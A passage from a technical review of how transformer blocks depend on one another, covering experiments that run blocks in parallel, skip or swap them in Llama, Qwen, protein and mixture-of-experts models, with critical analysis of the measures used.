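All of these results come from models that Puzzle had rebuilt, possibly by removing attention from the blocks that depended on each other least. Other teams ran similar experiments on ordinary models. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the middle blocks of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 blocks, and of BERT-Large, an older model with 24. They did not retrain Llama.

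Running the middle blocks in parallel did less harm than skipping them but more than reversing their order. Putting them in random order did the least harm, and replacing them all with copies of the central block did the most, so the blocks do different things even though they tolerate being moved around. Running the blocks in parallel reduced performance most on school mathematics problems and less on tests of common sense. Averages over many tests can therefore mislead, since some tasks may need the blocks in sequence much more than others.

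Sun and colleagues combined the parallel blocks differently from NVIDIA, and this affects the comparison. They averaged the blocks' outputs:

X + (h₁(X) + h₂(X) + … + hₙ(X)) / n

Averaging the outputs of ten blocks adds each contribution to the stream at a tenth of its normal length, so part of the damage may come from shrinking the contributions rather than from the missing dependencies. Sun and colleagues also found that feeding the averaged result back through the same parallel blocks several times improved the scores, and that the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. They suggest that some blocks contribute only once others have prepared their input. But ten repetitions of a one-tenth contribution also restore its full length, so the repetitions may have been undoing the averaging. Running the same experiment with sums instead of averages would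 distinguish between these explanations.

In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) took each stretch of consecutive blocks in Llama 2 7B, ran its blocks side by side, summed their outputs, and measured the model's perplexity. The intact model's perplexity was 6.2.

| Change to Llama 2 7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Blocks 15 to 25 in random order | 9.1 |
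| Blocks 17 to 27 all in parallel | 9.3 |
| Blocks 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 9.1 |

Deleting stretches of blocks raised perplexity much faster than shuffling them did, and averaging the weights of several blocks into one was about as bad as deleting them. Calvo González and colleagues call the effect of shuffling surprisingly low and infer that many blocks work at the same level of abstraction. The effect is low compared with that of deletion, but the blocks are only loosely coupled, not independent. Shuffling still raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.3, which means the probability the model gives to the correct next token fell by a third on (geometric) average.

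Running blocks in pairs works over a much longer stretch of the model than running them in a single large group. In each pair, only the second block runs without its predecessor's output, and the next pair reads a stream that contains both blocks' contributions. Pairing blocks 4 through 29 shortens the model from 32 steps to 19, compared with 23 for the single large group, at about the same perplexity. Groups of three did less well.

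To gain speed, the team had to change the scheme slightly. Both attention sublayers of a pair take the same stream as input, and both feed-forward sublayers then take that stream with the two attention outputs added, so each feed-forward sublayer does receive the neighbouring block's attention output. With fourteen blocks paired, Llama 2 7B produced a token up to 1.29 times as fast, and its MMLU score fell from 45.8 to 45.3. The score dropped to 40.8 with sixteen blocks paired and to 35.2 with eighteen. Llama 3.2 3B had a similarly sharp drop, from 54.8 with ten blocks paired to 46.9 with twelve. Fine-tuning the paired blocks raised the 46.9 to 53.0, still below the original model's 56.1.

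Calvo González and colleagues found their pairs by trial and note that no theory predicts the best grouping. A dependency map looks like a good way to predict it, because the entry for two neighbouring blocks measures the same change that pairing them makes. An easy test would be to compute the map for Llama 2 7B, run each pair of neighbouring blocks side by side, one pair at a time, and check whether the entries rank the pairs by how much pairing harms the model.

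Experiments that swap blocks also need care, because tolerance of a swap can't serve as a general measure of how replaceable a block is. Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring blocks does less harm than deleting one, and took this as a sign that some blocks can run in either order. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared exchanging two blocks with replacing one by a copy of the other. For every pair of blocks in every model, exchange disturbed the predictions no more than replacement did, as expected when both blocks still run. Garcia then used the two tests to choose blocks for deletion. In Qwen3-8B, the blocks chosen by exchange were several times safer to delete than those chosen by replacement, while in Llama 3.1 8B the choice of test made no difference.

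### Ranking blocks by their sensitivity

NVIDIA's experiments lacked a comparison between groups that should be safe and groups that should not. Mudarisov and colleagues made such a comparison, though for dependencies inside a block rather than between blocks. Normally the feed-forward sublayer Φ reads the stream after the attention sublayer A has added to it. They let both read the same stream instead, so that the block computes x + A(x) + Φ(x). To predict where this is safe, they gave each block a score:

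C = ‖Φ(x + A(x)) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

C is a relative change that compares the feed-forward sublayer's contribution with and without the attention output in its input. It is in effect one entry of a dependency map made for sublayers, except that it divides by the length of the changed contribution instead of the original one.

They then changed more and more blocks, starting from the lowest-scoring, starting from the highest-scoring, or in random order, and recorded the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. In GPT-2-large, changing the 18 blocks with the lowest scores raised the loss by 0.02, or about 2% in perplexity, while changing just the four with the highest scores raised it by 0.29. The contrast was even greater in Mistral 7B, where changing eight low-scoring blocks raised the loss by 0.009 and changing four high-scoring ones raised it by 0.71, which doubles the perplexity. In the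 Pythia models the change made no difference, as expected, because their blocks already work this way by design.

This is the best evidence so far that measuring how a component responds to a missing contribution can predict whether it is safe to run components in parallel. The main text describes the ranking in terms of the formula above, but an appendix defines C differently, as a normalized version of DΦ·A − DA·Φ, which measures the effect of reversing the order. It is therefore somewhat unclear which score the team used. The reported speedups, 1.24 times for GPT-2-large and 1.10 times for Mistral, are estimates based on the sublayers' running times.

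A low score can also have two causes. The feed-forward sublayer may be insensitive to attention's output, or that output may be too small to have much effect. Entries in the dependency map have the same ambiguity.

### Are the contributions simply small?

Bercovich and colleagues favour the second cause and use the short contributions in the blue region to explain why fusion did little harm there.

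Small contributions can explain why running blocks in parallel was harmless but deleting one was not, even if blocks don't have separate jobs. As a rough calculation, suppose every contribution is 5% as long as the stream, and turning a block's input by a small fraction changes its contribution by the same fraction. Deleting a block then removes a vector 5% as long as the stream. Running it in parallel with its successor loses only 5% of the successor's contribution, or 0.25% of the stream, which is a twentieth as much. If all contributions were twice as long, the loss from deletion would double and the loss from running in parallel would quadruple.

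The same reasoning helps explain why longer groups do worse. A group of n blocks contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs in which the later block loses the earlier one's contribution. Fusing all 49 of NVIDIA's sublayers into one would have broken 1,176 pairs, while four groups break only 290 and fusing neighbours two by two would have broken 24. MT-Bench scores fell steadily as the groups grew longer, which is consistent with this explanation. The reach of the pairs in Llama 2 7B is also consistent with it, as is the fact that whole blocks, which turn the stream further, failed much sooner than feed-forward sublayers.

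How strongly a block responds to a change matters as well as the size of the change, and the calculation assumed a value for that response. Block 70 of the 49-billion-parameter model seems to respond more strongly than block 69 to the loss of sixteen predecessors, although the streams they normally receive differ by just one contribution. Bercovich and colleagues also assumed, without measuring it, that the sublayers respond only slightly to small changes in their input.

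A low entry can mean that the earlier block contributes little or that the later block is insensitive to the contribution. This difference doesn't matter to an engineer, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know how the model computes. If later blocks are insensitive to what earlier ones write, the model contains separate computations that happen to be arranged in sequence. If the contributions are small, the model may instead be changing the residual stream in many small steps, each of which depends on the combined result of the earlier ones. Skipping one step then hardly changes the next, but the fiftieth may still depend heavily on the previous forty-nine together.

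One could tell these explanations apart by replacing the missing contribution with a random vector of the same length and angle to the stream. If the later block's output changes about as much as it does for the real contribution, the low entry reflects the contribution's size. If it changes much more for the random vector, the later block is specifically insensitive to the earlier block's contribution, and it would be fair to call the two blocks independent. None of the parallel-running experiments included this control.

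Later engineering work has relied on size alone. *Accelerating LLM Decoding with In-DRAM Parallelism* (Xu, Kubo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for running language models inside memory chips, where much of the hardware would otherwise sit idle while one sublayer waits for another. Each sublayer begins by multiplying its normalized input by a matrix W. If the stream is x and the current sublayer is about to add u, the next one needs W(x + u), which equals Wx + Wu. The chips compute Wx while the current sublayer is still working and add Wu once u is known. They can apply the normalization at the end because it only rescales.

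This is exact so far, but it takes more arithmetic. The method saves time by computing Wu coarsely. If u is a fifth as long as the updated stream, a 10% error in u causes only a 2% error in the next sublayer's input. With this method, Xu and colleagues generated text up to 1.41 times as fast as with ordinary sequential execution on the same kind of hardware. They didn't need a dependency map because the next sublayer still receives an approximate update. Omitting Wu entirely would turn their method into a parallel run.

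## Block-skipping maps of Llama 3.1 70B

NVIDIA's maps describe models that Puzzle had rebuilt. In work presented at NeurIPS 2025, Csordás and colleagues at Stanford University mapped an unaltered model, Llama 3.1 70B, in which all 80 blocks have attention. They were studying how large models use depth, rather than looking for blocks to merge. Within one pass, a block can only use results from earlier blocks, so a deeper model could in principle take more steps of reasoning before it chooses a token. The team wanted to know whether large models do this or spread the same kind of computation over more blocks.

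### The maximum over tokens and problems

Csordás and colleagues measure the relative change in a later block's contribution, ‖h − h̃‖ / ‖h‖, at every token. For each entry of the map, they take the largest value at any token of any text, rather than averaging over the text as NVIDIA's engineers did, because a late block might be important only rarely, when a problem needs a long computation.

An average over tokens could easily hide a block that strongly affects a later one at very few tokens. Suppose the texts have 2,000 tokens, and skipping a block changes a later block's contribution by 1 at a single token and by 0.02 at all the others. The average change is 0.0205 and the maximum is 1. But the maximum would also be 1 if the change were 1 at every token, so it doesn't show whether a dependency is constant or appeared only once.

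A low entry in a map of maxima is therefore much better evidence than a high one, because it means that the later block's contribution hardly changed at any token in the sample. A single unusual token can produce a high entry. For instance, if the block normally adds almost nothing at that token, dividing by the length of its contribution inflates a tiny change. High entries can also come from different tokens, so even if skipping block 10 strongly changes block 20 and skipping block 20 strongly changes block 30, there may be no token at which a change travels from 10 through 20 to 30.

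The team fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, on arithmetic. Its later blocks seemed to have become much more important when the team took the largest changes over 20 problems, but when they looked at individual problems, they found the effect only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

The main maps use ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. Csordás and colleagues focused on mathematics because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to skipped blocks. Ten problems are too few to detect rare dependencies reliably. If a dependency occurs in one problem in a hundred, the chance that a sample of ten misses it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If it occurs in one in ten, the chance is still 35%. Taking the maximum keeps a rare dependency from being averaged out, but only if the sample contains it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of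 Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) and *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) also use the maximum when applying the measure to other models.

The colour scale of the maps stops at 1, so all larger values look the same as 1. A contribution that keeps its length reaches 1 when it turns by 60 degrees.

### Skipping a block at every token

The first map shows how skipping a block at all tokens changes the contributions of later blocks at all tokens. Skipping a block in the first half of the model often changes these contributions greatly, while skipping one in the second half changes them little.

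Csordás and colleagues also measured how much each skip changes the model's prediction. They computed ‖y − ỹ‖, where y is the list of next-token probabilities in the intact model and ỹ is the list after the skip, and again took the maximum. By this measure, the blocks in the second half matter about as much as those in the first. They conclude that the late blocks do important but mostly independent work on the prediction for the current token.

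The two results are compatible because the final matrix reads every block's contribution from the residual stream. Forty blocks could each raise some tokens' scores and lower others without using one another's outputs.

The equal importance of the late blocks is less certain, because a maximum can make a rare effect look like a common one. Suppose skipping a block moves two candidates' probabilities at a single token from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. The change is 1.13, out of a possible 1.41. A block that does this once in ten problems looks as important as one that does it at every other token. So nearly every block has a large effect on some token, but the blocks' average effects may differ greatly. This would also fit Lad and colleagues' finding that small models keep most of their accuracy when they lose a middle block.

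### Skipping a block only at earlier tokens

The first map mixes two kinds of influence. A block can affect later blocks at the same token, through that token's stream, and at later tokens, through attention. To isolate the influence on later tokens, Csordás and colleagues picked a random position in the text and skipped the block at every token up to and including that position. They measured changes only at the tokens after it, where the block was left in place.

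Suppose Tom has three boxes of four apples each and eats two apples. A model could multiply three by four as soon as it has read about the boxes and store the result in the stream of the last token it has read. At a later token, attention could fetch the 12 and the model could subtract 2. If block 50 did the multiplication, skipping that block at the earlier tokens would remove the 12, so some block after it should add something different at the later token.

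In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the team found almost no effects of this kind, except in a few blocks at the very top. Skipping second-half blocks also changed the predictions for later tokens much less than skipping first-half blocks did. The team infers that the late blocks don't compute intermediate results for later use. The low values are convincing for these ten problems because each is a maximum, so even the most affected token changed little.

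Part of the decline follows from the transformer's design. Only the 20 blocks after block 60 can read its results at later tokens, while 70 blocks can read those of block 10. The last block can't affect any later token within a single pass. A model therefore does better to compute a result early if it will use that result again at later tokens. But the design doesn't force the values for individual pairs of late blocks to be low. Block 61 could depend on what block 60 wrote at earlier tokens as heavily as block 11 depends on what block 10 wrote there.

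The same pattern appears in Llama 3.1 8B and in Llama 3.1 405B, the parent of NVIDIA's 253-billion-parameter model. The second half of the 405-billion-parameter model begins at block 63, counting from 0, so it includes the fifty blocks from which Puzzle removed attention. Even before Puzzle changed anything, skipping one of these blocks at earlier tokens evidently had little effect on the others at later tokens. Puzzle's search therefore probably isn't the only cause of the blue region in NVIDIA's map. The comparison doesn't show how strongly these blocks depended on each other within a single token's stream, which is the only way they can affect each other once their attention is removed.

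All these experiments keep the text fixed, so late blocks can't send results back to the first block through newly written tokens. If the model writes down "12", all 80 blocks can use the result of the multiplication from then on. Csordás and colleagues see step-by-step solutions as a way for models to combine, in writing, results that they don't combine inside a single pass.

### Direct effects

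When block 10 is skipped, the change in block 30 includes the effects of the resulting changes in blocks 11 to 29. The third map shows only the direct effect of an earlier block on a later one. To measure it, the team removed the earlier block's contribution from the input of one later block at a time and otherwise kept the stream as it was in the intact run. They then measured the relative change in that later block's contribution, without passing the change on to the blocks after it.

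In the three-block example, skipping block 1 halves what block 3 adds, so the total effect is 0.5. Subtracting only block 1's own contribution, (0, 1), changes the stream before block 3 from (2, 2) to (2, 1). Block 3 reads only the first entry, so it still adds (0, 4), and the direct effect is 0. Block 1 affects block 3 only through block 2. For neighbouring blocks, the two effects are equal because there is no block between them.

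With normalization, the direct effect would not be exactly zero, because removing a contribution rescales the rest of the stream. Under RMSNorm without learned factors, block 3 would receive a first entry of about 1.26 instead of 1 and add about 26% more. Rescaling alone can therefore produce moderate values in a direct map.

The formula in the paper doesn't match this procedure. In the paper's notation, hₗ is the stream that enters block l, and the altered input for measuring the effect of block s is

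hₗ − hₛ

This removes the embedding and everything that the blocks before s added, and it keeps what block s added. To remove only block s's contribution, as the accompanying text describes, the input would have to be

hₗ − (hₛ₊₁ − hₛ)

For blocks 1 and 3 of the example, the printed version gives (2, 2) − (1, 0) = (1, 2). Block 3 would then add (0, 2), and the direct effect would be 0.5 instead of 0. The printed version is probably a mistake. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) uses the default settings of the Stanford team's published code and describes subtracting the earlier block's stored contribution.

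The direct map for later tokens has a few scattered bright spots. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these mark mechanisms that involve several blocks and several tokens, such as induction heads. An induction head is a part of an attention sublayer that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Alder" and later "Mrs" again, the head finds the token that followed "Mrs" the first time and raises the score of "Alder". It relies on an earlier block to record, at each token, which token came before. A bright spot could come from such a pair of blocks, which need not be close together. The map shows where such mechanisms might be but doesn't identify them.

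Direct effects can also mislead, because subtracting a block's contribution may produce a stream that never occurs. Suppose an early block adds (0, 1), and the next block always erases the second entry by adding its negative. A third block then receives 0 there whether or not the early block ran, so the total effect is 0. But subtracting the early block's contribution from the third block's input, after the erasure, makes that entry −1. If the third block uses that entry, its contribution changes, and the map shows a direct dependency on something that was no longer in the stream.

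This could be common in Llama 3.1 70B, where many blocks in the first half seem to erase features from the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's contribution and the stream it receives. The cosine is near zero at the start, where the model may mainly be collecting information from neighbouring tokens, and then mostly positive for a stretch. For the rest of the first half it is largely negative, so the contributions point partly against the existing stream. Around the middle it turns positive, which suggests that blocks begin to strengthen existing features. The researchers acknowledge that the cosine can miss new information. If a block erases one feature and writes another at right angles to the stream, only the erasing affects the sign.

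### Contribution sizes and the logit lens

The cosine changes sign at about the depth where the contributions become smaller relative to the stream. One would expect some decline in relative size anyway. Before training, every sublayer adds a vector of about the same length, and if these vectors are at right angles to each other, the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of blocks. Each contribution's relative size should then halve between blocks 10 and 40 and fall by another 30% by block 80. Larger weights in later blocks could make up for this, but most training uses weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero.

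That would be a gradual decline, but the measured sizes stay fairly steady through the first half and then drop sharply. The weak second half of the first two maps may therefore reflect small contributions rather than independent blocks, as in NVIDIA's blue region. The Stanford team didn't run the random-vector control that could distinguish these two explanations.

To study what the late blocks do, Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens, a method the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. It applies the model's final normalization and final matrix to the stream after a middle block, which gives next-token probabilities as if the model ended there. They compared these early predictions with the real ones by KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and by how many of the five most likely tokens the two sets of predictions share.

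By both measures, the early predictions start to approach the final one around the middle, at the depth where the contributions shrink and the influence on later tokens fades. This supports the idea that the second half gradually refines a prediction. The early predictions alone would be less convincing evidence, because the final matrix was trained to decode the last stream. An earlier stream might contain the answer in a form that this matrix can't decode, and later blocks would then be converting it. Kapl and colleagues therefore trained a small correction for each block to apply before computing the prediction. On simple puzzles that assign values to variables, their ordinary 24-block model nearly reached its final accuracy by block 18, three quarters of the way through.

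### The depth score

If the model builds results on results, harder problems should make more use of the later blocks. To check this, the team reduced each map to a single number. They took the maps for later tokens, split the texts at several positions within the answer, and averaged each block's row to get its importance eₗ. The depth score is the average block number, weighted by importance:

d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

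In a four-block model with importances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 2. With four equal importances, it is 2.5. The team also calculated a version in which eₗ is the effect on predictions for later tokens.

Csordás and colleagues used two question sets, MATH and MQuAKE. MATH contains mathematics problems sorted by difficulty. MQuAKE questions chain several facts together, such as asking for the capital of the country where someone was born, and the dataset lists the number of links in each. With 20 random examples at each level, the depth score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of links.

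A flat score is limited evidence because the score depends only on how importance is distributed over the blocks. If a hard problem doubled the effect of every block, the score would stay the same. The score also changes little when only a few blocks become more important. In a model with 80 equally important blocks, the score is 40.5, and doubling the importance of blocks 61 to 65 raises it only to 41.8. With 20 examples per level, a shift that small could be hard to detect.

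The choice of questions also limits what the maps can show. A difficult MATH problem may have a longer solution than an easy one without any single token being harder to predict, in which case the model wouldn't need more blocks per token. This objection doesn't apply to MQuAKE, whose answers are short names. But if the model can't chain four facts in one pass, its maps won't show a four-step computation, regardless of how much depth that computation would require.

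Another test, residual erasure, doesn't use the score. The team replaced one token's residual stream after a block with an average stream, which contains nothing specific to that token, and measured how much the answer changed. Repeating this at each block shows how far into the model the token is still needed. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens in an arithmetic problem mattered equally until about the middle of the model, and later steps didn't use more depth. One would have expected the numbers for later steps to matter through more blocks, since the model can use them only once it has the earlier results.

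*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports a somewhat different result. It tests models on family stories in which they must work out how people are related, and the questions get harder as the number of relationships to combine increases. On harder questions, pretrained models generally used more blocks to combine information across tokens. Some of the larger models also reached plausible answers in fewer blocks on easier questions. The evidence was limited for pretrained models and clearer after fine-tuning on the task. This is probably a better test than MATH's difficulty levels because it varies the number of steps directly. Models may therefore adapt their depth, though the effect appears to be small in ordinary pretrained models.

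### Do the late blocks waste depth?

Csordás and colleagues argue that models use their depth inefficiently. A model only needs to get its few most likely tokens right to solve a task, but half of its blocks seem to adjust the exact probabilities when they could be combining information.

Whether this is waste depends on what the model is for. Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to the actual next token in all kinds of text, much of which could continue in many ways. A block that slightly improves many of these probabilities therefore serves the training objective. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B has the same weak second half in its map for later tokens, and its late blocks are harder to justify because people use it to get answers.

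Csordás and colleagues compared 132 pretrained models from a public leaderboard and found that deeper models tend to perform better, even after accounting for the widths of the residual stream and the feed-forward sublayers (p < 0.0001). The extra blocks therefore seem to be useful, perhaps because they divide the work into finer steps.

To look for finer steps, the team took two models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 28 and 48 blocks. They trained a linear map from the stream at each depth of the smaller model to the stream at each depth of the larger one, and found that streams at the same relative depth matched best. They took this to suggest that the larger model spreads the smaller one's computation over more blocks. But some such match would appear anyway, because both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next one. The larger model could also be doing new computation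 in the part of its stream that the linear maps failed to predict.

How dispensable a model's late blocks look depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that later blocks seem expendable when a test only compares the probabilities of given answers, but matter when the model has to write out its reasoning. This fits with the fixed-text experiments, which block the route by which an error in one written token carries over to all the following ones.

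The Stanford team's training experiment suggests that the unused depth is not inevitable. The team trained small models of 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic problems, some with the standard design and others with MoEUT, which reuses the same weights at different depths. Each model was trained either on whole problems or only on the answers, which the question fully determines. The team applied residual erasure to four examples and reported that in all the models, later steps of a calculation used more depth.

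The captions in the paper's appendix are worded more cautiously. According to them, the standard model didn't use its second half when it also had to predict the questions, much like the large language models. It used significantly more of its blocks only when the questions were left out of the training objective, while MoEUT used more in both cases. One plausible explanation is that questions are largely unpredictable, so a model that has to predict them uses capacity to spread its probabilities correctly.

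Using more depth didn't always mean better answers, however. On problems longer than those in training, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Within each design, models that did not learn the questions used more of their depth and were more accurate than models that did. Among the models that did learn the questions, MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard model but was less accurate.

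Kapl and colleagues found a similarly mixed relationship in language models with 1.7 billion parameters. They compared ordinary training with two methods, MIDAS and LIDAS, that start with a shallow model and insert copies of its middle blocks during training. They also tried LN-Scaling, which shrinks the normalized inputs of deeper blocks to limit the residual stream's growth.

| Training method | Depth score | Mathematics word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
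|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | baseline | 13.75 | 34.84 |
| MIDAS | higher | 16.07 | 40.88 |
| LIDAS | higher | 18.59 | 47.34 |
| LN-Scaling | lower | 11.00 | 44.38 |

All four models predicted ordinary text about equally well, so the ordinary model's weak late blocks did not hurt its text prediction. The two grown models reasoned better and had higher depth scores, which supports the view that ordinary training leaves useful depth unused. But the LN-Scaling model had the lowest depth score and still beat both the ordinary model and MIDAS on the simple reasoning tasks. Growing a model also changes more than its depth score, for instance by making its blocks repeat similar roles, so the better reasoning may have another cause.

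## The same maps in Qwen, reasoning models and protein models

Csordás and colleagues made their main maps using Llama 3.1, so the weak effects in the second half of the network could be specific to Meta's models. Other teams have since made similar measurements on Qwen, Gemma, reasoning models and protein models.

### Qwen 2.5 and its reasoning versions

Hu and colleagues studied twelve models built on Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's open model family. At each of four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, they compared a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a reasoning model that writes a long solution before it answers, and the distilled models were trained to imitate its solutions. The tasks were choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday description (HellaSwag), solving math word problems (GSM8K) and solving problems from a math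 competition for strong high-school students (AIME 2024). If long reasoning or hard problems needed more computation per token, later blocks should matter more in the distilled models and on AIME.

Hu and colleagues made maps for later tokens in the same way as the Stanford researchers. At every size, skipping a block in the second half changed later contributions much less than skipping one in the first half. But they compared the maps only by eye, which can show that a region is weak in both models but makes small differences between them hard to see. They published these maps for HellaSwag and GSM8K, but not for AIME.

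For numerical comparisons, they instead estimated an "effective depth", the point where a model seems to switch from computing new features to refining its prediction. They placed this point in three ways:

- where the cosine between the contributions and the residual stream turns from negative to positive;
- where the KL divergence between the logit lens's early prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum;
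- where the five likeliest tokens in the early prediction first overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

None of these involves skipping a block, so they can't confirm the maps directly. They also disagree with each other. For the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 blocks, they put the switch at these fractions of the total depth:

| Task | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
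|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A ratio of 0.07 would mean that the model starts refining its answer after two blocks on GSM8K, while the overlap indicates that the switch comes after 24. The KL threshold probably causes this disagreement. If the divergence is unusually high after the first block, the next value can fall below half of that peak even though the early prediction is still far from the final one. Hu and colleagues warn that their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, "exhibit some instability".

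The disagreement also affects their conclusion that the effective fraction of the depth stays about the same as models grow, so that larger models contain more ineffective blocks. For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, only the cosine supports this. By the cosine, the number of blocks after the switch rises from 7 in the 28-block model with 1.5 billion parameters to 17 in the 64-block model with 32 billion. By the KL divergence, it is 5 in both models, and by the overlap, it is 4 in the small model and 3 in the large one.

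The result for reasoning models depends less on the choice of measure. Apart from the outlier, the distilled models' values mostly lie within a few blocks of those for the other versions. On GSM8K, the switch measured by cosine comes earlier in the distilled model than in the instruction-tuned one at all four sizes. So these models probably reason better because they write more intermediate steps, rather than because they use more blocks for each token. The distilled models learned by imitation, so the result may not extend to models that learn to reason by trial and error.

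### Skipping blocks while a model writes its answer

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked at the writing process itself. They had models answer ten GSM8K questions in up to 2,048 tokens each, always choosing the likeliest next token. They mapped Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using four interventions on an earlier block:

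| Intervention | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Skip the block throughout the question and the answer | Total effect |
| Skip it only while the model reads the question | Influence on the answer through what the block wrote during the question |
| Subtract its contribution from one later block's input | Direct effect |
| Do the same, but only for tokens in the answer | Direct effect during writing |

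Skipping a block only during the question is the closest match to the Stanford map for later tokens, except that the skipping stops at the start of the answer instead of at a random position. Skipping blocks in the middle of the model had the largest effects, so the answer's tokens apparently depend on results that those blocks stored during the question.

Middle blocks also stood out under the other three interventions. The sensitive region was narrow in the smallest Qwen3 model and broader in the 14-billion-parameter one. In Gemma, it was spread over several parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues describe these differences from heatmaps and give no numerical summary.

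Zhang and colleagues' finding agrees with the Stanford maps about the last blocks but not the first. Both teams mapped Llama 3.1 8B. Csordás and colleagues found strong effects from the first half of the model, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that removing blocks at either end disturbs later computation less than removing those in the middle. Like the Stanford maps, NVIDIA's map showed a strong effect from block 0, though in a different model.

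Part of the disagreement may come from how the teams combine measurements across tokens. The Stanford team takes the largest change at any token. For the two skipping experiments, Zhang and colleagues average a block's contributions over all tokens before comparing them. Suppose a later block adds (1, 0) at each of two tokens, and skipping an earlier block changes these contributions to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The relative change is 1 at both tokens, but the average contribution is still (1, 0), so the measured disturbance is zero. Skipping an early block could therefore look harmless if it changes later contributions in different directions at different tokens. For the direct effects, Zhang and colleagues compare the contributions token by token and then average the results, which avoids this cancellation but still dilutes an effect that is strong at only a few tokens.

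The measured disturbance also depends on which text the altered model processes. If the model writes its own answer after a skip, the answer may differ from the original, and some of the disturbance then comes from the different wording. The paper doesn't specify whether the team kept the original answer in these runs. The team did keep it when measuring direct effects, where it recomputed only one later block at a time.

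To study what middle blocks contribute, Zhang and colleagues gave the models word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule (ABBA) with different words. They trained a simple classifier to recognize the rule from a block's contribution on one set of words, then tested it on the other set. The classifier did best with middle blocks, which suggests that their contributions contain information about the pattern that doesn't depend on the particular words. This makes it more plausible that later blocks use middle blocks' results for reasoning, but the patterns are much simpler than the word problems used for the maps.

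### Protein language models

A protein is a chain built from about twenty standard kinds of amino acid, so a model can treat each amino acid as a token. Siji and colleagues mapped 26 models from seven families, with up to 15 billion parameters. ProGen2 and ProGen3 generate proteins from left to right, the way ordinary language models generate text. ESM2, ESM3 and Profluent-E1 learn to fill in hidden amino acids from the context on both sides. DPLM and DPLM2 also use both sides, but they restore a corrupted sequence over many passes. ESM3 and DPLM2 can process a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence.

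In models that use context on both sides of a token, every token can influence every other, so there are no "later tokens" in the Stanford sense. The team therefore hid 15% of the amino acids and skipped a block at a random 20% to 80% of the hidden positions and a random 20% to 80% of the visible ones. It then measured changes at the hidden positions where the block still ran. In a protein of 200 amino acids, for example, the team would hide 30, skip the block at 6 to 24 of them, and measure changes at the other hidden positions. It repeated this four times for each of 40 proteins and took the largest change.

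Late blocks have weak effects on later blocks in almost all the models. In the protein model ESM2, the pattern is already visible at 35 million parameters and becomes clearer with size. At 15 billion, skipping any one of many blocks in the second half hardly changes what later blocks do at other positions. The pattern is therefore not specific to human language or to predicting the next token.

All five families that use context from both sides have a second weak region among their early blocks. Siji and colleagues suggest that these blocks refine features at each position mostly separately, and that other positions receive the results only later. If so, the blocks may still depend strongly on one another within a position, which this map doesn't measure. Skipping them at every position would reveal such dependencies. The two ProGen families lack the early weak region, but they differ from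 the others in both their training objective and which tokens they can attend to, so either difference could be the cause.

ESM3 differs most from the rest. Removing one of its early blocks has the weakest effects, and its late weak region is less distinct. Siji and colleagues gave it either the sequence or the structure of the same proteins and compared the resulting residual streams. The two were very similar through about the first 60% of the blocks and then diverged. ESM3's ability to predict the effects of mutations also stayed nearly flat until about this depth. They propose that the early blocks bring sequence and structure into a common form and that the later blocks do most of the computation for the task. DPLM2 handles both kinds of input without this division, but it started from a model trained only on sequences, and it uses the same prediction head for both. It is hard to tell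 which of these differences explains the lack of division, because only one size of ESM3 is publicly available to test.

### Models with experts

ProGen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces a large feed-forward sublayer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. ProGen3 also has weak late blocks, but unlike ProGen2's map, its map doesn't become more uneven as the model gets larger. Siji and colleagues see this as possible evidence that experts help a model use its depth.

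Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, tested this idea more directly by training text models with and without experts. They summarized each map as a "causal score", the average relative change over all the rows, divided by the square root of the number of blocks.

| Model | Causal score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 million parameters | 0.30 | 17.56 |
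| With experts, 400 million used per token | 0.36 | 15.89 |
| Ordinary, 1 billion parameters | 0.31 | 14.52 |
| With experts, 1 billion used per token | 0.34 | 13.82 |

Mixture-of-experts models had higher scores and predicted text better. But they also had far more total parameters (2 and 7 billion), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing tokens to experts. The scores are also averages, so they don't show which blocks caused the increase.

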